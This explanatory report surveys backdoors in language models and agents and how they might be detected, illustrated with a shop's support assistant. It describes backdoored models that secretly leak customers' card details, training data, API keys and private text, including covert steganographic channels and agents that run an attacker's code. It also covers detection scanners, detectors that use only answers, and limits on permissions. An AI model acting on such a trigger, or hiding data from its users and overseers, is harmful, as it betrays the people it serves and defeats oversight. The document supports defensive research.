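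In a smaller demonstration, the trigger was wording on a checkout page, so a shopper could set it off by buying something. Fogel and colleagues ran an ordinary browsing agent on a model with the altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three runs that didn't reach the checkout.

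This backdoor is in the template, not the weights, so replacing the template would remove it but retraining the weights wouldn't. The template is readable text, and the attacker adds fewer than ten lines, so comparing it line by line with the maker's official version would reveal the change. But many harmless templates also differ from the official ones, because developers often edit them to add their own instructions or safety rules. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted 3,130 distinct templates in GGUF, a format that puts a model and its template in one file.

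A hash check is also of limited use here. Makers usually publish full-size weights, while other people produce the compressed GGUF files that many users run, so there may be no official hash to compare against. Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag the altered file either, because the template contained only ordinary instructions for arranging text.

A simple template backdoor checks for an exact phrase, so a user who words the request differently won't activate it, whereas Dong's adapter often responded to paraphrases. Software that rewrites a user's message before it reaches the template could remove the phrase. A hosting company that uses its own template would unknowingly disable the backdoor.

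### Holding the model and renting it

An integrator can act on most of these findings if it has the model files, but it can mainly just ask questions if it only has API access.

| Where the trigger is | What an integrator with the files can do | What an integrator that rents can do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Compare them with the original, fine-tune on clean data, and test again | Ask who trained the model last and on whose data |
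| An adapter | Run the model without it | Ask whether the host loads one |
| The chat template | Compare it with the official version or replace it | Ask where the host got it |

Fine-tuning a rented model through the provider's service might weaken a backdoor, but the experiments above suggest that the backdoor could still partly work. Changing the prompt may not help either, since Kandpal and colleagues couldn't develop a successful defence from prompts alone.

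For the garden tool shop, which only rents, an inheritance check comes down to five questions:

1. Who trained the model last, and on whose data? The maker started with open weights and fine-tuned them for customer service, which would probably have weakened a simple trigger that was already there. It wouldn't have weakened one in the support conversations that the maker bought for that training, and no later training has had a chance to do so.
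2. What does the host load besides the weights? The shop should ask for the exact name and source of the model file, any adapter and the chat template. If the host made none of these changes itself and can't say who did, a republisher could have added the trigger after the maker had finished.
3. Does the trigger reach the model unchanged? The shop sends the full text of each email, so a phrase or a writing style would arrive intact. Translating or summarising emails first might remove both, but a trigger based on the email's topic would probably survive.
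4. Can the payload do anything in this application? A malicious link needs only a reply to appear in. Stealing an order record needs a tool call in a format that the shop's software accepts, and the assistant does have an email tool. A command to install a program would fail because the assistant has no tool that could run it.
5. Will the answers still be true tomorrow? The shop's routing service picks the cheapest host each day, and another host may run a different copy of the model with a different template. The shop would have to fix the host and the model version, or ask the same questions about every host on the router's list.

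## Working out who loses what

When a trigger reaches the model and the payload works in the application, the damage depends on the information available to the model and the actions it can take. Its weights may hold traces of private training data, requests may include private text, and software may carry out the model's tool calls. Each of these puts different people at risk, and the person who receives the bad answer often isn't the one who loses most.

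### Integrators that lose their training data

Fine-tuning puts private examples into a model that somebody else made. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the publisher of the original model can later extract many of those examples using only ordinary queries.

Before release, the publisher trains the model to answer a secret request by repeating, word for word, a question from its training data. The request includes the question's first word. The publisher also trains the model to decline if no question starts with that word, which cuts down on invented questions. An integrator then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and puts it online. When the publisher sends the secret request, the model repeats the integrator's questions. The publisher doesn't need to know what the data is about, because the model has learned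 to repeat whatever questions it was trained on.

Guessing the first words of the questions is fairly easy. In a public collection of 50,000 training examples, the questions began with only 797 different words, and most began with one of a handful. The publisher also has to find applications built on its model, but developers often name their base model publicly. For developers who don't, the researchers designed a second backdoor that identifies the model.

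Tests of the attack used four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, either general instructions or a set that included financial questions. In the best result with no knowledge of the private data, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly. When the attacker knew the first words of the questions, the figure rose to 94.9%.

Some of this leakage would happen even without the backdoor. The largest backdoored model's answers averaged 49 out of 100 for how closely they matched real training questions in the general data, while a normal model given the same request averaged 19. The backdoor also left general ability intact. The largest model scored 79.9% on a standard knowledge test with the backdoor and 79.6% without it, so an integrator comparing benchmark scores would have no reason to reject the backdoored version.

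The attack depends on a common default in fine-tuning software. If $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the default is to minimise

$$-\log p(x \mid \theta) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The first term teaches the model to produce the question, but a support assistant needs only the second, which teaches it to answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues identify the first term as the basis of the attack and list TRL, Hugging Face's popular training library, among the tools that include it by default. Training on the answers alone should therefore remove much of the risk, though an integrator would still want to test that.

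They also tried training for longer, adding noise to protect individual examples, and checking whether the model was unusually good at repeating its training data when asked plainly. These defences did worse, and none stopped the attack without making the model much less useful. Clean fine-tuning can weaken the backdoors described earlier, but in this attack it supplies the data the attacker wants.

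The attacker gets the questions but not the answers. The researchers argue that the questions are worth more, because anyone who has them can get good answers from a strong model. In customer support, the questions are emails from real people and contain their names, addresses and complaints, so a stolen dataset harms those customers as well as the business that collected it.

In the garden tool shop's case, the maker fine-tuned the model on old support conversations it had bought. A dishonest publisher of the base model would be stealing from the maker and from customers of the businesses those conversations came from. The publisher could rent the same model from the hosting company, and the shop would never see the requests, though the host might. Each answer contains one question, so recovering 76.3% of 5,000 questions takes at least 3,815 requests, all with similar wording. If the shop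 had a private model fine-tuned on its own tickets, the attacker would have to send those requests through the shop's assistant, where they would be much easier to notice.

### Passwords and keys in the training data

An attack that looks for questions by their first word is poorly suited to finding a password in the middle of an email. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that looks for credentials such as API keys, which give software access to a paid or private service.

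The attacker tampers with the program files that come with the weights and define how the model works. While the integrator fine-tunes the model, this code looks for text that resembles a credential and makes the model memorise each match, along with a numbered request that will later retrieve it. The training computer needs no internet connection, because the secrets leave only when the integrator puts the finished model online and the attacker sends the numbered requests.

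This attack begins like ordinary malware, which the integrator runs by loading the model, but it leaves a backdoor in the weights. The model would therefore still contain the stolen secrets even if someone deleted the malicious file after training.

Li and colleagues report success rates above 98% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. They counted only exact copies that the attacker could confirm. Each secret comes with a check code, which lets the attacker tell a real key from one the model made up. The malicious code also keeps the extra training out of the loss figures the integrator monitors. The attack got past the noise-based privacy method, a content filter and a code audit.

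Many integrators would run such code without much thought. Of 60 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, nearly half require users to run the publisher's own code. Li and colleagues also cite a survey of five model-sharing sites that found more than 45,000 projects with code that runs when someone loads the model. None of the sites isolates this code. Many developers wrongly believe the setting that allows it to run only lets the software read a description of the model.

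An attacker with a stolen key can enter the integrator's systems or run up charges within minutes. But the key's owner can cancel it, which isn't possible with a customer's address, and will often see the misuse in a bill or an access log. An integrator that finds both keys and addresses in its old tickets has good reason to remove the keys before training, since a support assistant has no use for them.

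### End users whose private text leaks through ordinary answers

A business that never fine-tunes a model still sends it private text. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide part of such text in normal-looking answers. Someone who knows the code can recover the hidden text from an answer without access to the model or the rest of the conversation.

In this code, each token stands for one bit, 0 if the number the model assigns to it is even and 1 if it is odd. At each step, the model picks a token that continues the sentence and encodes the right bit, so 32 tokens can carry 32 bits, enough for four letters. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to do this without special software running alongside them.

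The attacker publishes the model as a tool for, say, summarising documents or answering emails. The attacker then only needs to see its output. A company might publish a report that the model helped write, or the attacker might send an innocent email and decode the reply.

This attack has no trigger because the model hides text in everything it writes. The attack therefore falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor, and false triggers can't reveal it. But every answer contains evidence of the attack, whereas a usual backdoor is inactive most of the time.

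The paper's summary gives 87% accuracy for the attack, but its detailed results show that this figure is for new secrets in prompts the model had seen during training. When the prompts were also new, the Llama-based model got all four letters right 56.1% of the time and the Ministral-based model 59.7%. Generating three answers and taking a majority vote on each bit raised the best accuracy above 97%, but an attacker who gets only one email reply can't do that.

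A longer secret is less likely to arrive intact. An address of 30 letters needs 240 tokens, perhaps two or three paragraphs. If each group of four letters has a 56.1% chance of arriving intact, and errors in one group don't affect the next, the chance of a perfect copy is about 1%. But the attacker may not need a perfect copy. The Llama-based model got 97.1% of individual bits right on new prompts. If the errors were spread evenly, about six of the 30 letters would be wrong, and a person could often guess the address from the others.

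The model's task in the experiment was also easier than it would be in practice, because the secret was always four letters at the start of the prompt, labelled as a key. Finding a shopper's address in a long order record is harder, and Meier and colleagues didn't test it.

People usually spotted the hidden messages in tests, although the researchers describe the messages as able to evade human detection. Three people judged each answer, and the researchers took the majority view. When shown a normal answer beside one with a hidden message, the judges told them apart 86 to 91% of the time. With single answers, they were right about 80% of the time. Odd spellings and capital letters gave the messages away. The judges knew what to look for, though, and a shopper who sees a misplaced capital letter in an email would probably think nothing of it.

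The models also got worse at some tasks. On a test of following precise instructions, the fully fine-tuned Llama model's score fell by 19.4% and the Ministral model's by 55.3%. A business that tried the Ministral model would probably choose a different one.

At the garden tool shop, whose private text is at risk depends on who sees the reply. A stranger who writes to the shop gets an answer based on their own order and the shop's system prompt, so the system prompt is the main thing they could steal. Shoppers have more to lose if the assistant's output is published. For example, if the shop asked it to turn a month's tickets into a public page of common questions, anyone who knew the code could read whatever the model had hidden in the page.

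### When the output is an action

A person can read a strange reply before acting on it, but if the model outputs a tool call, the shop's software may carry it out before anyone looks.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this with agents, which are models that use tools or websites to carry out tasks. They used two standard sets of tasks, one in which the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline and one in which it browses websites. They planted the backdoor at three points in the supply chain, and its payload sent private information about the user or the user's request to an outside address.

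| Where the poison entered | Poisoned share | How often the triggered agent leaked information |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from a data supplier | 2% | Over 80% |
| Tools or websites that a teacher model used while producing examples | 5% for customer service, 2.3% for browsing | 100% for customer service, 91.7% for browsing |
| The base model's weights, before clean fine-tuning | 50% of the attacker's own training data | Above 90% for customer service, near 100% for browsing |

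The high rates after clean fine-tuning conflict with the results of Zhan and colleagues, whose ordinary backdoors fell to 20% or less after similar training. Part of the difference may be that Boisvert and colleagues started from a model that had seen as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Someone who publishes a whole model can train it that way, but a data supplier can't, so the bottom row of the table applies more to republishers and makers than to data sellers.

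Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also improved the customer service model, which completed 23% of its tasks before and 39 to 44% afterwards. The researchers worry that this makes a backdoored model look like an upgrade. The original model had no extra training, so most of the gain probably came from the useful examples around the poisoned ones. A developer would still see an improvement and have little reason to look further. The browsing agents were much weaker, completing at most 16% of their tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how easily a model learns to leak than about products people use today.

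The victims may never have any contact with the agent. Suppose the trigger is hidden in a product review that the garden tool shop's assistant looks up. A man asks when his sister's shears will arrive, and the assistant sends the order record, which contains her name and address, to the attacker before answering him. The answer looks normal, so neither he nor his sister has any sign of the leak.

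Other software may not detect the leak either, because an outgoing call with customer details isn't always suspicious. The shop's assistant has to send an address to a courier, for example. Two commercial-style filters, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, hardly reduced the leaks in customer service. Using GPT-5 models to judge each action gave very uneven results. The "mini" version caught every leak by the browsing agent without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. The researchers conclude that a filter has to take into account what the user asked for and what the agent has already done.

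### Coding agents and the systems they can reach

A coding agent can often run commands on a developer's computer, so a backdoor in one can do much more than a backdoor in a shopping chatbot. Microsoft published two posts on this problem in November 2026. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and model copies can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model.

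Lazarus needs no training data or training run. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the attacker repurposes parts of the model that are rarely active. When the trigger appears, such as a change of date in the middle of a routine task, the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already has. Anyone who can alter the stored weights can do this, including someone who has broken into a company's storage, so models that a company built for itself are also at risk.

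Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use the technique, and that advanced AI agents can spot the altered neurons, most reliably when they can compare them with the original weights. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's head of security, told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*). He pointed out that Microsoft's post gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that a scanner that catches experimental changes may not catch those an attacker has designed to evade it.

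A data supplier may also be able to backdoor coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases. Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In Zhang's experiments the backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

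But 0.1% is a lot of text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would train on 80 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 80 million of them. That is about 48,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, compared with the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. The attack still had some effect when the poisoned share was 200 times smaller, though it was presumably much less reliable.

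Success rates for agents can also overstate the damage. Dong and colleagues found that some of their model's malicious commands couldn't run. *Kerkoporta* (2026), another study of coding agents, defines an "emit rate", which counts every triggered test in which the model produces the malicious tool call, even if the call fails.

When a call succeeds, it first harms the developer's employer, whose passwords and source code the agent can reach. If the attacker uses that access to alter a product, the damage spreads to everyone who installs it, as it would with a real flaw in Mada's Linux test.

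### Providers that were themselves deceived

A hosting company that unknowingly serves a stranger's backdoored model may lose no data or money to the attacker, but its customers will probably blame it. They saw the bad answers come from its API and can't tell whether the company altered the model or failed to check it.

The company can defend itself if it kept good records. If it recorded the file's hash when it downloaded the model, and the same file is still on the stranger's page, that is strong evidence that someone altered the model before the company received it. If the stranger has deleted the page, the company has only its own records, which a dishonest company could have forged. Boisvert and colleagues warn that well-hidden backdoors make it harder to work out who was responsible.

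A backdoor is expensive even if it is found early. According to AI News, Microsoft's scanner can detect backdoors but can't remove them, so the main option after a positive result is to discard the model. The host would have to move every customer to a different model, and each customer would have to test its application again. A false positive would cost about as much.

The host is most likely to find the backdoor but also has the most to lose from announcing it. A careful host might quietly replace the model, which would protect customers from then on but leave them unaware that somebody may already have their data.

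### A month of tickets at the garden tool shop

Suppose the shop has grown and now receives 50,000 tickets a month, of which 40 contain a trigger. The payload is a malicious link, and the rates come from BadStyle's test on support tickets. Each rate is the share of answers that contain the link, so multiplying it by the number of tickets gives the number of replies with the link.

At a 97% success rate, the link appears in about 39 replies to triggered tickets. At a false-trigger rate of 2.5%, it also appears in about 1,249 replies to the other 49,960 tickets. Both rates are the worst for the attacker in BadStyle's biblical-style tests, and they may come from different models. At the best false-trigger rate, 1.0%, the link would still appear by accident in about 500 replies.

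The accidental links would probably do most of the harm, so with a payload like this, accidental triggers can be more useful to the attacker than intended ones. If the attacker wrote the 40 triggered tickets, the 39 replies go back to the attacker, but the other 1,249 go to real shoppers. If 5% of those shoppers clicked, about 62 people would reach the attacker's page in a month, even if the attacker never emailed the shop.

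It would also be very hard to hide, because at 2.5%, one ordinary ticket in 40 produces the link. The shop gets about 70 tickets an hour, so the first accidental link would probably appear within about an hour. The table is based on the assumption that one in 200 shoppers who receive the link reports it to the shop, and that the attacker never does.

| False-trigger rate | Accidental links in a month | Share of all the links that the attacker set off | Chance that a shopper reports one within the month |
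|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,249 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 1.0% | 500 | 7% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 21% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 61% | 12% |

The attacker's own tickets would outnumber the accidental ones only if the false-trigger rate were below about 0.08%, or one ordinary ticket in 1,290. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 3,900 ordinary tickets without a single false trigger. BadStyle used 200, so its 2.5% rate represents five false triggers, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.7%. For the shop, that would mean roughly 400 to 2,900 accidental links a month.

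The shop might take one shopper's report of a strange link for an ordinary model error, but the same address turning up in 40 replies a day would be hard to explain that way. The shop could then gather the tickets behind those replies and look for something they had in common, such as old-fashioned or formal wording. The tickets that set off the backdoor by accident would help the shop find the trigger, but they would also hide the attacker, whose own tickets would be only 3% of the pile.

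A different payload would change who loses. Suppose the backdoor issued a £20 refund instead of adding a link, at the same rates, and every refund went through. The attacker would get about £776 a month, while the shop would give away nearly £25,000 to customers who hadn't asked for it. Few of them would complain, but the shop's accountant would notice. If the payload emailed order records to the attacker, shoppers would see nothing wrong and the accounts would look normal, so the shop would have to check its log of outgoing emails to detect it.

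### Losses and who might notice them

| Victim | What they can lose | Who is placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator that rents a model | Its system prompt, money from unwanted refunds, and customers' trust | Its own staff, through complaints, accounts and records of tool calls |
| Integrator or maker that fine-tunes a model | The questions in its training data, and any passwords or keys among them | Whoever keeps the request logs, and the owner of a stolen key once someone uses it |
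| End user | Private text sent to the model, or money lost through a malicious link | The end user, if the link looks wrong. For hidden text, only someone who knows to look for it |
| Third party | Personal details in somebody else's order, or the security of software written with the model | The integrator, through records of tool calls, or a developer who reviews the code |
| Provider that was deceived | Its reputation, and the cost of withdrawing the model | The provider, which has the weights and can compare answers across customers |

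## Testing and limiting a model that can be reached only through an API

Before letting its assistant answer real customers, the garden tool shop could send the model thousands of test emails and look for strange replies. If a share $q$ of the test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ prompts include it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the shop needs about $3/q$ prompts.

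| Share of test prompts that contain the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it | Chance of including it in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1% |

A test finds the backdoor only if a prompt includes the trigger, the model produces the payload, and the shop recognises it. If the attack success rate is 50%, the shop needs twice as many prompts as it would at 100%. Software can easily find unfamiliar links in three million replies, but it can't reliably detect slightly bad advice.

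The trigger may also be far rarer than one in a million. If nobody but the attacker would ever write it, the shop's old emails won't contain it. Guessing works only for the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester could put 1,000 different tokens in each prompt and cover every one-token trigger in 50 prompts, assuming the backdoor still works when the trigger is surrounded by unrelated tokens. Covering every two-token trigger would take about 2.5 million such prompts, because there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. Covering every three-token trigger would take about 125 billion.

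Blind testing is much better at finding a badly made backdoor, because the tester can trigger it by accident. At a false-trigger rate of 1%, the lowest in BadStyle's test of the biblical style on support tickets, 300 ordinary tickets have a 95% chance of producing the malicious link at least once. At 0.05%, the shop would need 6,000 tickets for the same chance. Running a few thousand old tickets through the model is worth doing, although a clean result is only weak evidence against a carefully made trigger.

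A tester can also find a backdoor with an inexact version of its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

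Some circumstances are easy to test because their number is limited. The shop could try every date in the next five years with about 1,800 prompts, and pad a conversation to many different lengths. It should run these tests with its real system prompt and tools in place. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that an attacker can spread a trigger across several parts of a prompt, so a tester who sends only bare questions might leave out part of it.

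### Backdoors that queries can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

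The method uses digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to create one. The dishonest company builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its possible signature. An ordinary application fails the check, so the classifier processes it normally. If the signature is valid, the hidden mechanism determines the decision.

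Without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, a tester who can only send queries can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help the tester make a new one.

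This black-box result applies to any classifier. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, since the basic construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't activate the backdoor without the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger but much narrower result for testers who have the weights. It covers two simple types of network, one based on random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even if the tester also has the training data. The proof for the first type assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the second assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding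 a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

Neither proof is about language models. Training changes a language model's weights a great deal from their random starting values, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in those values could survive it. The black-box idea is easier to apply to language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A model's maker, or anyone else who can edit its weights, could in principle do the same.

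*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only supply training examples, which pair triggered inputs with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. To install the backdoor, ordinary training has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggered. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training won't install the backdoor, so a data supplier can't install a working backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

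Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the trigger rule secret. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggered examples. The defender's models, trained on the same number of examples, reached 85 to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a complicated way, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

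The theory assumes a defender who has the model's weights and representative examples of triggered inputs. An API customer normally starts with neither. After an attack, however, the shop might have plenty of examples in its logs. If hundreds of replies contain the same malicious link, the shop could use the emails that prompted them to train a separate filter to recognise whatever triggers the backdoor.

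### What a scanner can do with the weights

The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 tries to get examples of triggered inputs from the model itself, so it doesn't need to be given any. It relies on three signals. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less varied. Backdoored models also tend to repeat parts of the data that poisoned them, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger.

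The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates what follows, often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings and collects strings that keep recurring. It adds pieces of these strings to simple questions and measures how the model's attention and output change. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

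Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors whose payload was a fixed sentence and five of the six that made a model write insecure code.

It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A hosting company that scans hundreds of models would want a much tighter estimate, because it may throw away a good model after a false alarm.

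The scanner is also best suited to triggers that are fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on these and say they didn't study triggers that vary or depend on context. *ToxScreen* (2026) adds that the scanner's threat model covers only triggers at the start of the prompt, not ones that move around or are spread through the text. The scanner might therefore miss a trigger such as a writing style, or a codebase like the one in Mada's Linux test.

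A backdoored model may not leak any of the data used to train its backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised this data. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger.

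One test model produced a villain's quotation when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.18. For a backdoor with a fixed, meaningless trigger, it scored only 0.40. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on fixed phrases, so the two methods may work well together.

Reconstructing a trigger defined by its meaning is even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this using a model's internals and already knew the payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

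An API customer can't run any of these methods. The scanner needs to send a marker alone, but the provider's software puts the customer's text after that marker. The customer also can't see the model's attention. The shop can ask its host to scan the model and share the results, which is useful if the host is honest.

### Detectors that use only the model's answers

Kandpal and colleagues didn't find a prompt that reliably disabled their backdoor. Later researchers have used prompts to detect backdoors instead. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) show the model an example of careful reasoning and ask it to reason the same way about the question it has been given. A backdoor links the trigger directly to the attacker's answer, so the reasoning may contradict the answer. They then use a second prompt to check for contradictions and for differences from the model's original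 reply.

The method detected 71.5 to 95% of multiple-choice questions containing a meaningless two-letter trigger on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. It detected 68 to 78% on GPT-4 and Gemini when the trigger was a sentence or a writing style. It did worse on some tasks that required a written answer, detecting 41% of style triggers in school maths problems on GPT-4o.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. On three sets of general questions, the method flagged 3 to 28% of clean inputs, depending on the model and the questions. On a set of algebra questions, it flagged 57 to 77%, probably because the models often changed their answers when they reasoned at length. If an application handles 10,000 messages a day and one contains the trigger, even the 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms, and the method might still miss the one real attack.

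Li, Mao and colleagues planted all their backdoors by adding hidden rules to prompts, as a dishonest middleman might. They didn't test backdoors in weights. They also suggest that small models may reason too poorly for the method to work. The method is better suited to detecting wrong answers than additions to right ones. If the shop's assistant correctly explains the refund policy and then adds a malicious link, its reasoning may still be consistent.

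*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a newer method, which starts with an ordinary question and keeps sending each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain expect the conversation to drift towards the fine-tuning data, where a trigger may appear. They tried 20 starting questions, with up to ten steps each, on six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters.

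The method found a backdoor in five of the six models. Only 19.2% of the conversations found one, but one success is enough to raise suspicion about a model. Of the conversations the method flagged, 92% had reached a backdoor. Repeating the same question worked in only one of 120 combinations of question and model. Stopping after four steps identified the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

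That comes to about 80 queries per model, which any API customer could afford. But the test was easier than a real search would be. Each model had backdoors from 11 categories, so there were many triggers to find, and the payloads were obviously malicious strings. A real attacker might plant one trigger with a payload that looks like normal text. The test found nothing in the sixth model, so a negative result isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

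Two other detectors have better published results but need more information. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload by starting with each token in the vocabulary and following the most likely continuations. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which many APIs don't fully provide. ICLScan puts a few examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor tends to learn another more easily. The tester must know what kind of payload to look for.

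Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models, where it scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ICLScan's developers reported almost perfect results with 10 to 20 queries. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried both methods on their own models, BAIT found 43 to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day, and ICLScan found 0 to 67% across four families. Bullwinkel and colleagues were promoting a competing scanner, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on the developers' figures alone.

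### What identity checks can establish

Identity checks can help show whether the API is still serving the model that passed a test. Different kinds of check require the customer to trust different parties.

Fingerprinting compares a model's answers with those of a known model. It needs no help from the provider and can reveal that a cheaper model has been substituted, but it is poor at detecting backdoors because a backdoored copy of the right model is meant to give the same answers to ordinary questions.

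A publisher's digital signature on a model file shows that the holder of the publisher's key approved that exact file. Like a hash check, the signature protects a hosting company from republishers who alter the file, but it doesn't show an API customer that the host is running the signed file.

Attested hardware can help customers check whether an API is serving the official release of a model. Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies that software. If the software also records the hash of the model file, a customer can compare it with the hash of the official release. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the software uses the file it recorded. The attestation should also cover any adapter, chat template and hidden system prompt.

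All of these checks compare the running model with a reference copy, so, like the hash check, they can't detect a backdoor that is already in the reference copy. If the maker put a trigger in the official release, the checks would give the garden tool shop strong evidence that it was using that release, but they wouldn't reveal the trigger.

Signed records of how the maker trained the model provide stronger evidence, but they don't rule out a backdoor either. A maker can honestly record that it trained on a dataset without knowing that someone had poisoned the data. For the simple networks that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, a customer would also need proof that the trainer chose the random numbers honestly.

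Identity checks are still useful to the shop because they let it keep relying on last month's tests. If a backdoor appears, they also help show whether it was in the maker's release or somebody added it later.

### Limiting what a triggered model can do

An integrator can watch for the payload in live use without knowing the trigger, because the attacker or an innocent customer supplies it. The integrator only has to notice or block what the model does next, whereas testing requires guessing what the attacker will send. Microsoft recommends monitoring models in production alongside testing and treats its own scanner as only one part of a broader defence.

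Narrow permissions are the most dependable limit because ordinary software enforces them. The shop's email tool could send messages only to the address that wrote in, and the assistant could look up only orders linked to that address. An attacker's trigger then couldn't make the assistant send one customer's order record to someone else. The software could also remove any link that doesn't lead to the shop or one of its couriers. In the earlier example with 50,000 tickets a month, that rule would have removed the link from all 1,288 affected replies.

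Limits on spending work in the same way. In the version of that example where the payload was a £20 refund, capping automatic refunds at £200 a day would cut the shop's monthly loss from about £26,000 to about £6,000. But honest customers would sometimes have to wait for a member of staff, and the man asking about a present for his sister might need to prove which order he means.

Limiting the model's permissions doesn't help when the attacker wants only a reply, as when someone types a trigger to extract the system prompt. The shop should therefore keep passwords, private discounts and other secrets out of the prompt. This takes almost no effort and also protects the shop from people who get the prompt by other means.

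Human approval can stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. It is most useful when the trigger comes from an email, a web page or a customer's ordinary words, because staff then see the action before it affects anyone. If checking a reply takes 30 seconds, checking all 50,000 replies a month would take about 417 hours, the working time of two to three people. Checking only the 5% that contained a link or issued a refund would take about 21 hours.

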